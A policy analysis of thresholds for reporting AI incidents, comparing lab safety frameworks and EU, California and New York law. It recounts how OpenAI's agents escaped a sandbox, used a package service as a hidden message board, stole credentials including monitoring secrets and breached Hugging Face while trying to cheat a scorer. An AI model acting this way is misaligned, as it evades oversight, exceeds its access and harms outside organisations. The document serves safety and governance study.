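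The TCLs set a lower threshold for harm, but Google still decides from capability assessments whether a model has reached a TCL. They also leave out cyberattacks and manipulation, though Google says it may add more TCLs. A model that could help with many medium-sized hacks but no severe ones therefore reaches no level. Karnofsky's tripwires started at $10 billion in damage, but Google doesn't put a number on "significant" or "severe", so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model has reached a level.

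### Moving the alarm after it goes off

After an alert, Google's experts judge how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if they find the risk acceptable and the model still "distant from a CCL", the plan may include "updating the alert threshold".

This clause makes sense because a test can turn out to be much easier than the real task, and an alarm based on it would then go off for every new model. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the alarm was false. The framework doesn't require an outsider to approve the change or limit how often Google can make it, so Google could keep raising the threshold as its models improve. A public record of each change, with the evidence for it, would help outsiders tell whether Google had corrected a flawed test or lowered its standard.

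### How incidents enter Google's framework

Before a release, Google's assessors may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when judging how strong the safeguards must be. The safeguards must be stronger if people often try to misuse similar models, and can be weaker if they rarely do. After a release, Google may update its assessment in light of new incidents, but it doesn't have to, however many occur.

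A low count justifies weaker safeguards only if Google would have detected most of the events. The framework applies the same reasoning to misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. For a model at the stealth level, which by definition can get round basic oversight, a short list of known misbehaviour is poor evidence that the model behaves well. Google also considers tests of the model's tendencies, which can partly compensate for this.

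### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says a Critical model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

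On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did this because of strong preliminary test results, without proof that Astra was Critical. Acting when a level cannot be ruled out has much the same effect as a safety buffer.

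### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August, OpenAI described its new rule for incidents in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it made the changes because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and the early results for Astra.

Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft and pass suspicious cases to more thorough checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

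A single incident is enough to meet this threshold, and doubt leads to a pause. When the document company had no rule, it left its agent running under the same kind of doubt.

Under this rule, whether an alert causes a pause also depends on how fast staff investigate it. If they need two hours to clear a typical alert, nearly every serious alert will cause a pause, including the false ones. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep better logs, but it also gives researchers a reason to call an alert false just before the deadline. Someone outside the research teams could check for this by reviewing a sample of cleared alerts.

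In August the monitoring covered all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it covered any use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Some evidence suggests that the monitoring would have helped. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it should catch, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of failure would be.

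### OpenAI's November account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has extended monitoring to most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools.

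OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same account. Nearly all the delay in a response therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build an off switch. OpenAI had halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September.

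OpenAI's rules for disclosure are less definite. Under a framework from 16 September, employees report possible misalignment, and safety staff investigate and decide which cases to publish. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) explains that a separate track handles complex cases, especially those that affect other organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI still has to develop more objective criteria for what it must disclose. The framework therefore sets no level at which publication becomes compulsory.

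The missing level matters because OpenAI had earlier kept quiet about its agents' activity on a German wiki site. It later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its published cases don't show how often misalignment occurs. Outsiders can use the cases to learn what kinds of failure to expect, but not to calculate a baseline rate or detect an increase.

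### Is there a new Preparedness Framework?

In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. At the end of September the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its practices for safer training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the revision since. If it hasn't, the 30-minute rule is set out only in a blog post, and OpenAI could drop it without amending any formal policy.

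OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement may work just as well, but OpenAI should make clear who now has to act when a model reaches a threshold.

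### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and to delay development if necessary. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

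Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. It has kept some commitments that apply if it is confident that its rivals are doing the same.

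Version 3.1, from April, adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. This commits Anthropic to nothing in advance, so it isn't a tripwire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He reports that Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, supported the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

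Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive for capability thresholds, because one company's restraint removes only part of the danger if a rival already sells a model that can help build a weapon. It is much less persuasive for incidents. If Anthropic's own agent breaks into a hospital's network, the harm to the hospital is the same whether or not a rival has a similar agent. A company could therefore make its capability pauses depend on competitors and still promise unconditionally to stop its own systems after a breach.

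### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, and as of 13 November the latest version was 3.4, from 8 July. Its thresholds include the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold depends partly on how AI systems are used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have some ability to act independently and to deceive.

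Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by either a capability or an observed result. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic explains that doubling means two years' progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

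If Anthropic waits to observe a doubling in the rate of progress, the acceleration will already be well under way. One of Google's critical capability levels (CCLs) has the same problem, since a model reaches it only after it "has been used to accelerate AI development". Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses might be sensible. For example, a sustained 25% rise in the rate of progress could trigger an outside review.

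Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. The Greek news site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

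### A proposed limit on capability itself

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving, industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even a system with the right aims could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

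To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities that a model gave to the N words that actually came next, then

Perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

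Perplexity would be convenient for a shared threshold because it is a single number that developers can track during training. But according to Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

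The condition for passing the first threshold is more promising as an early warning. OpenAI wants it to focus on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If monitoring got worse as models improved, a developer would have to stop because a safeguard was failing, before anyone was hurt. But the proposal doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring.

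### Capability triggers against incident triggers

A capability trigger can fire before anyone outside the company uses a model. This matters most for dangers such as engineered pathogens, where there may be no smaller incident first. A company can also run a capability test once before release, but it has to monitor for incidents as long as people use the model.

The main difficulty is that developers can't measure dangerous capabilities very precisely. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage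 risk anyway, which was sensible given how close the result was to the threshold.

A capability trigger tied to release can also fire too late. The July incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, and the main cause was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Astra, which OpenAI flagged as possibly Critical a few weeks later, was not involved.

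Incident triggers can catch such failures because they are based on what a system does with the access it actually has. They only work if someone detects the incident and the incident is small enough to survive.

Capability and incident triggers can also inform each other. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because of a capability result. An incident should likewise reopen the capability assessment, because it may reveal an ability that the tests missed. Google's framework allows for this but doesn't require it. A firmer rule would suspend a model's last assessment after any confirmed breach of a security boundary, until staff had repeated the relevant tests.

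The document company can't run these tests itself, but it can ask its supplier which levels the agent's model has reached. If the model has reached a level for stealth, the company should suspend the agent after fewer warning signs and check more of the tasks where nothing seemed to go wrong.

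## Which incidents must be reported by law, and which fall below the line?

A company can't change a legal duty to report incidents the way it can change its own safety rules. By December 2026 the European Union and California had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's was about to take effect. Most of the triggers in these laws apply only after serious harm, or at least an injury, has occurred. The document company would probably first have to report an incident under ordinary data protection law.

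### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results, which Sidhu and colleagues quote:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
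- serious harm to property or the environment

The clause on fundamental rights is the only one that doesn't mention death or use the word "serious", so as written, even a minor infringement counts.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in hiring and finance, must report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider has 15 days from learning of a serious incident to tell the authorities in the country where it happened. The limit is 10 days if somebody died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. A provider must report sooner if it establishes sooner that the system probably caused the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first.

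The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take "appropriate measures". Article 73 therefore requires a response, as a threshold should, but the authority decides what it is.

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that "has harmed or is likely to harm" the collective interests of people in several member states. Since likely harm is enough, this could give some early warning, though only after someone has broken the law. Article 73 leaves some doubt about whether a provider must report such a breach when no serious incident has occurred, but draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats it as a separate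 trigger.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026?

In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

It is unclear whether this also delays incident reporting. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as in force from that date for AI in certain regulated products. But the postponement covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. Some countries may also have no authority to receive the reports. In July, Data Protection Report expected most member states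 to miss the August deadline for setting up these authorities.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty that is more clearly in force. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the supervisor within the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks, partly through incident reporting. The Code names four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The Commission gave signatories a one-year grace period on enforcement, which ended on 2 August 2026.

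The document company's supplier may well have to report to the AI Office under this duty. The document company itself probably doesn't have to report anything under the AI Act, because an agent that prepares tax summaries is unlikely to count as high-risk even after 2027.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote as any of the following:

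- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

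A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These figures don't apply to every kind of report. For example, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person is injured.

Deception is the only trigger that does not require harm, and it is narrow. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The model must also deceive its own developer, so if the document company's agent deceived the document company, the supplier would have nothing to report on that ground. The developer must also judge, without a numerical threshold, whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, so it can decide not to report deception it considers harmless.

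The developer has 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 no developer is required to report incidents to New York under it.

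### Where the document company's first report falls

Suppose the document company has customers in Europe, California and New York, and all the rules are in force. The table also includes the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* explains that the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it learns of a personal data breach. The EU has proposed extending this to 96 hours. Breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk are exempt.

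| Event | EU AI Act, if the agent were high-risk | California and New York AI laws | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | No report | No report | No report |
| Permission wrongly set, nothing opened yet | No report | No report | No report |
| Unauthorised access without loss | Possibly, as an infringement of rights | No report | Report, if personal data and a risk to people are involved |
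| Small loss | Probably, on the same ground | No report | Report |
| Wide damage | Report, within 2 days if it is a widespread infringement | No report, unless someone is injured or the damage passes $1 billion | Report |

The first report is required when the agent opens the dentist's folder, under a law that has nothing to do with AI. The dentist formally has the duty to report because the dentist controls the data. The company only stores the data, so it has to tell the dentist first.

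The American column is more surprising because thousands of customers could find their files at public web addresses without triggering a report under either state's AI law. The supplier estimated that a widespread leak would cause $500 million in losses, half of California's threshold, and much of that might not count as property damage.

A GDPR breach report is a poor substitute for an AI incident report. The privacy regulator learns whose data an AI agent exposed and how the company responded, but may never learn that many other companies run agents with the same flaw.

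### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed their own procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, tried it on ten incidents, and compared it with the EU and California rules. The procedure has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
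3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, the assessor escalates it immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
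6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Will irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

"Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response, and "alert" means they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means only that no international response is needed, so a national regulator might still act.

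| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted pro-Kremlin claims in AI training data | Escalate |
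| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to a user's violent chats before he carried out a school shooting | Discard |

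The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage case. It excluded the school shooting because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. That follows from the criteria, but it is an odd result for early warning, because a safeguard had apparently flagged the danger and, according to this account, the warning never reached anyone who could act on it.

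Grouping incidents made the biggest difference for Grok, whose users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. A single image might score level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole pattern level 4 or 5.

That score seems to depend on Gomez and colleagues' judgement that the harm was severe. When they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way of combining those scores. Gomez and colleagues still list both cases as escalated through the severity criterion. Their judgement is reasonable, but another assessor following the same scale could have discarded the cases or only issued an alert.

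### Four reasons why laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues blame under-detection on four features of the existing rules. One is that laws require reports only after confirmed harm, even when the person who sees the danger can't see the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft within hours but can't see what the thieves do with the model on their own computers. Under SB 53, the theft is reportable only once it has led to death or injury, which the developer might never learn. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

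Laws also assess incidents one at a time. California's SB 53 applies its catastrophic-risk limit to a single incident and has no rule for adding related incidents together. Ten thousand small leaks from one flaw would therefore each fall below the limit, even if their combined harm exceeded it.

Some legal thresholds are too vague to test quickly. To decide whether the agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", the document company would have to list the obligations, work out what would breach each one and look for signs of a breach in its logs. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) suggest choosing measurable stand-ins before an incident occurs. For the document company, one could be any file opened outside the customer's account.

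California's figures, by contrast, are easy to test, but a wide range of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but kills nobody and costs less than $1 billion.

Reporting laws are also written for events with a beginning and an end. An ongoing condition, such as a low rate of psychological harm among millions of chatbot users, has neither. For such conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a change in the rate of harm triggers a response.

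The test gives these criticisms only limited support. Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgement calls. Two of the ten also overlap, because the fake-news campaign and the planted training data share an entry in the AI Incident Database. More importantly, the sample includes no routine, harmless events, so the test can show that the procedure catches some serious cases but not how many false alarms it would raise in a normal week. The criticisms of the laws are better supported, because anyone can check them against the legal definitions.

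### Always-notify diseases and the EU's rules for banks

The rule for immediate escalation comes from public health. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza in people, without having to estimate how many more will follow.

This works for diseases partly because a laboratory can confirm smallpox. No equivalent test exists for "loss of developer control", so a company could spend days debating whether it has happened. Theft of model weights is a better candidate for an AI list because it is a definite event that a developer can confirm from its own records.

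For ordinary failures, Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at financial firms. DORA's detailed rules set limits on several measures:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Spread | Two or more EU member states |
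| Financial impact | More than €100,000 |

These limits are far below California's $1 billion, and a firm can check most of them within a day. The deadlines are also much shorter. A firm must report within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it, according to Taylor Wessing.

DORA also requires firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Suppose the document company has 4,000 customers, so the 10 per cent limit is 400. A faulty permission causes four leaks in one spring, each affecting a different 150 customers. Each leak is below the limit, but together they affect 600 customers, which is above it.

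A company can do this sum only for its own incidents. If a flaw in the supplier's file tool causes a small leak at each of fifty companies, none of them can see the pattern. Gomez and Machado note that detecting such patterns requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Even these aren't always enough, because some of the Russian influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence agencies and journalists.

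### Defining an incident by the safety case

Under Ortega's proposal, described earlier, developers would report any event that weakened a claim in their safety case (the written argument that a system is safe), instead of working from a fixed list of harms.

Ortega argues that this is easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. He imagines a developer that discovers someone is about to use its system to attack a water treatment plant. If no water or cybersecurity expert is on call, the staff may not know what could plausibly follow. With a written safety case, they would have done much of that thinking before release.

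Ortega's proposal covers only threats to national security, but the document company could use the same method. Suppose it claims that its access controls stop the agent from opening other customers' files. The wrongly set permission makes that claim false before the agent has requested anything, so the company would report earlier than under any of the laws in the table. A single blocked attempt would not be reportable, because the controls worked. A hundred blocked attempts in a day might be reportable if the company had also claimed that the agent rarely makes such requests.

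A company can avoid reports by claiming less, as Ortega acknowledges. He suggests that a government agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would close the loophole but bring back some of the vagueness he wanted to remove, because deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim is about as hard as deciding what the event could plausibly lead to.

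The proposal also applies only after public release, so it would not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and the July incident is a good reason to require it.

### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

No binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues. Other dangerous industries have had such rules for years. Ortega cites an American nuclear operator that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment building, a backup barrier against radiation, had been out of service for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. American laboratories must report within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

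The main argument for mandatory reporting is that developers see most AI hazards first and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them. A voluntary system would therefore probably leave many of the most important near misses unreported.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2025) summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Some warned that broad definitions create too much noise, and that companies forced to report may send poor reports just to comply. Others objected that precautionary rules are speculative and hard to defend politically. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, though it says the recommendations don't represent a consensus.

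The worry about noise is well founded. The document company confirms about four precursors a week, or roughly 200 a year. If a thousand similar companies reported theirs, a regulator would receive about 200,000 reports a year, compared with the 100 to 200 that the American nuclear precursor programme checks.

But the nuclear and laboratory rules cover only some near misses. They list particular failures that staff can recognise without estimating what might have happened next. An AI regulator could do the same, starting with theft of model weights, an agent that gets past a security boundary, and a safeguard that stops working for longer than a set time. The document company would then report the wrongly set permission and the opening of the dentist's folder, but not the 200 refused requests. It could send those to a voluntary scheme or give the regulator a yearly count. The regulator would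 still need to adjust the list as systems change, and the first version would surely miss something.

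## What warnings came before the AI incidents of 2026, and what did they trigger?

OpenAI's staff noticed its agents breaking their restrictions three times in the six weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work continued or restarted within days. Two months after the break-in, when OpenAI had changed its rules, a monitor caught another model within 15 minutes after it reached the internet. OpenAI also had a threshold for reporting violent users to the police. Staff judged that one user fell below it, and that user later carried out a school shooting.

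### A pause after smaller failures

OpenAI had already acted on small incidents at least once. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group used inside the company. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that tests before deployment hadn't captured. It then built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

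The pause seems to have been a judgement made at the time rather than a response to a preset threshold. It was still a sensible way to treat precursors, because it was easy to undo and the repairs came before the restart.

The new safeguards didn't cover OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In its first announcement of the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left them off on purpose because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. That is a fair reason to switch off a safeguard that makes a model refuse, but a much weaker reason to go without monitoring, which need not limit what the model does.

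### Six weeks of signals before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble back to training runs in May:

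- **8 May:** An agent had a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get round the restriction and failed.
- **12 May:** Another agent left a note on the package service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board.
- **26 May:** Agents used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
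- **27 June:** A security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity had crashed the package service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
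- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

The failed attempt on 8 May was a near miss, like the document company's blocked attempt. By 26 May the agents had succeeded, so a rule to stop work after any single success would have applied 46 days before the break-in. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in, and the alarm of 5 July six days before. OpenAI had plenty of lead time by the standards of computer security.

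The only signal that interrupted the tests was a crashed service, which OpenAI treated as a security fault. The leaders handling the crash didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had traced the board eight days earlier. Staff at Davis-Besse had the same problem. They recognised each fault but not what the faults meant together.

The repairs closed the routes out that responders knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had fixed the package service without finding out why its agents kept trying to get out.

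Part of the explanation was available beforehand. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47

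A count of unsolved tasks would have been a leading indicator that was easy to collect, since it didn't require catching an agent misbehaving. Its importance became clear only after the incident.

### A flat count that hid a worsening problem

OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

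An alarm on the total count would not have gone off. A company can avoid this by counting incidents at each severity level separately and setting a lower limit for the serious ones, though this causes a few more false alarms.

OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses during training, and sometimes received a reward for results they reached that way. Because training can strengthen whatever it rewards, a precursor found during training may be a cause of the later harm as well as a sign of it. This is a good reason to set triggers during training as well as in tests of the finished model.

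### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. The two companies connected their investigations only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored.

Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the breach. Its unnamed sources also describe earlier warning signs, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters couldn't establish whether these signs were linked to the attack. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them.

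OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, while agents were attacking the company's internal systems. The timeline in its technical report shows how much can happen during a response:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security monitor raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
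| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The response took 5 hours and 34 minutes, and the worst of the day's damage happened during that time. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August, a severe alert at 12:03 that staff couldn't clear would have led to a pause by about 12:35, two hours before the agents reached the secrets. This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as severe and had a quick way to stop the tests. OpenAI was still building one in late August.

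OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Misjudging the model's capability therefore also left OpenAI without this means of noticing incidents. In a later replay of the recorded activity, OpenAI's new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

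### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and 700 joined the attack. The agent that set up the new board on 8 July had decided that its task couldn't be solved legitimately. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours.

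At that speed, a daily count of agents on the board could have gone from zero to more than 50 between two readings, so a trigger for this kind of behaviour has to respond to the first case.

Few of the agents attacked Hugging Face for its own sake. They had worked out how to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, but concluded that the automatic scorer might check for cheating and reject their answers. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was wasted because, according to OpenAI, the version of the scorer it used didn't make that check.

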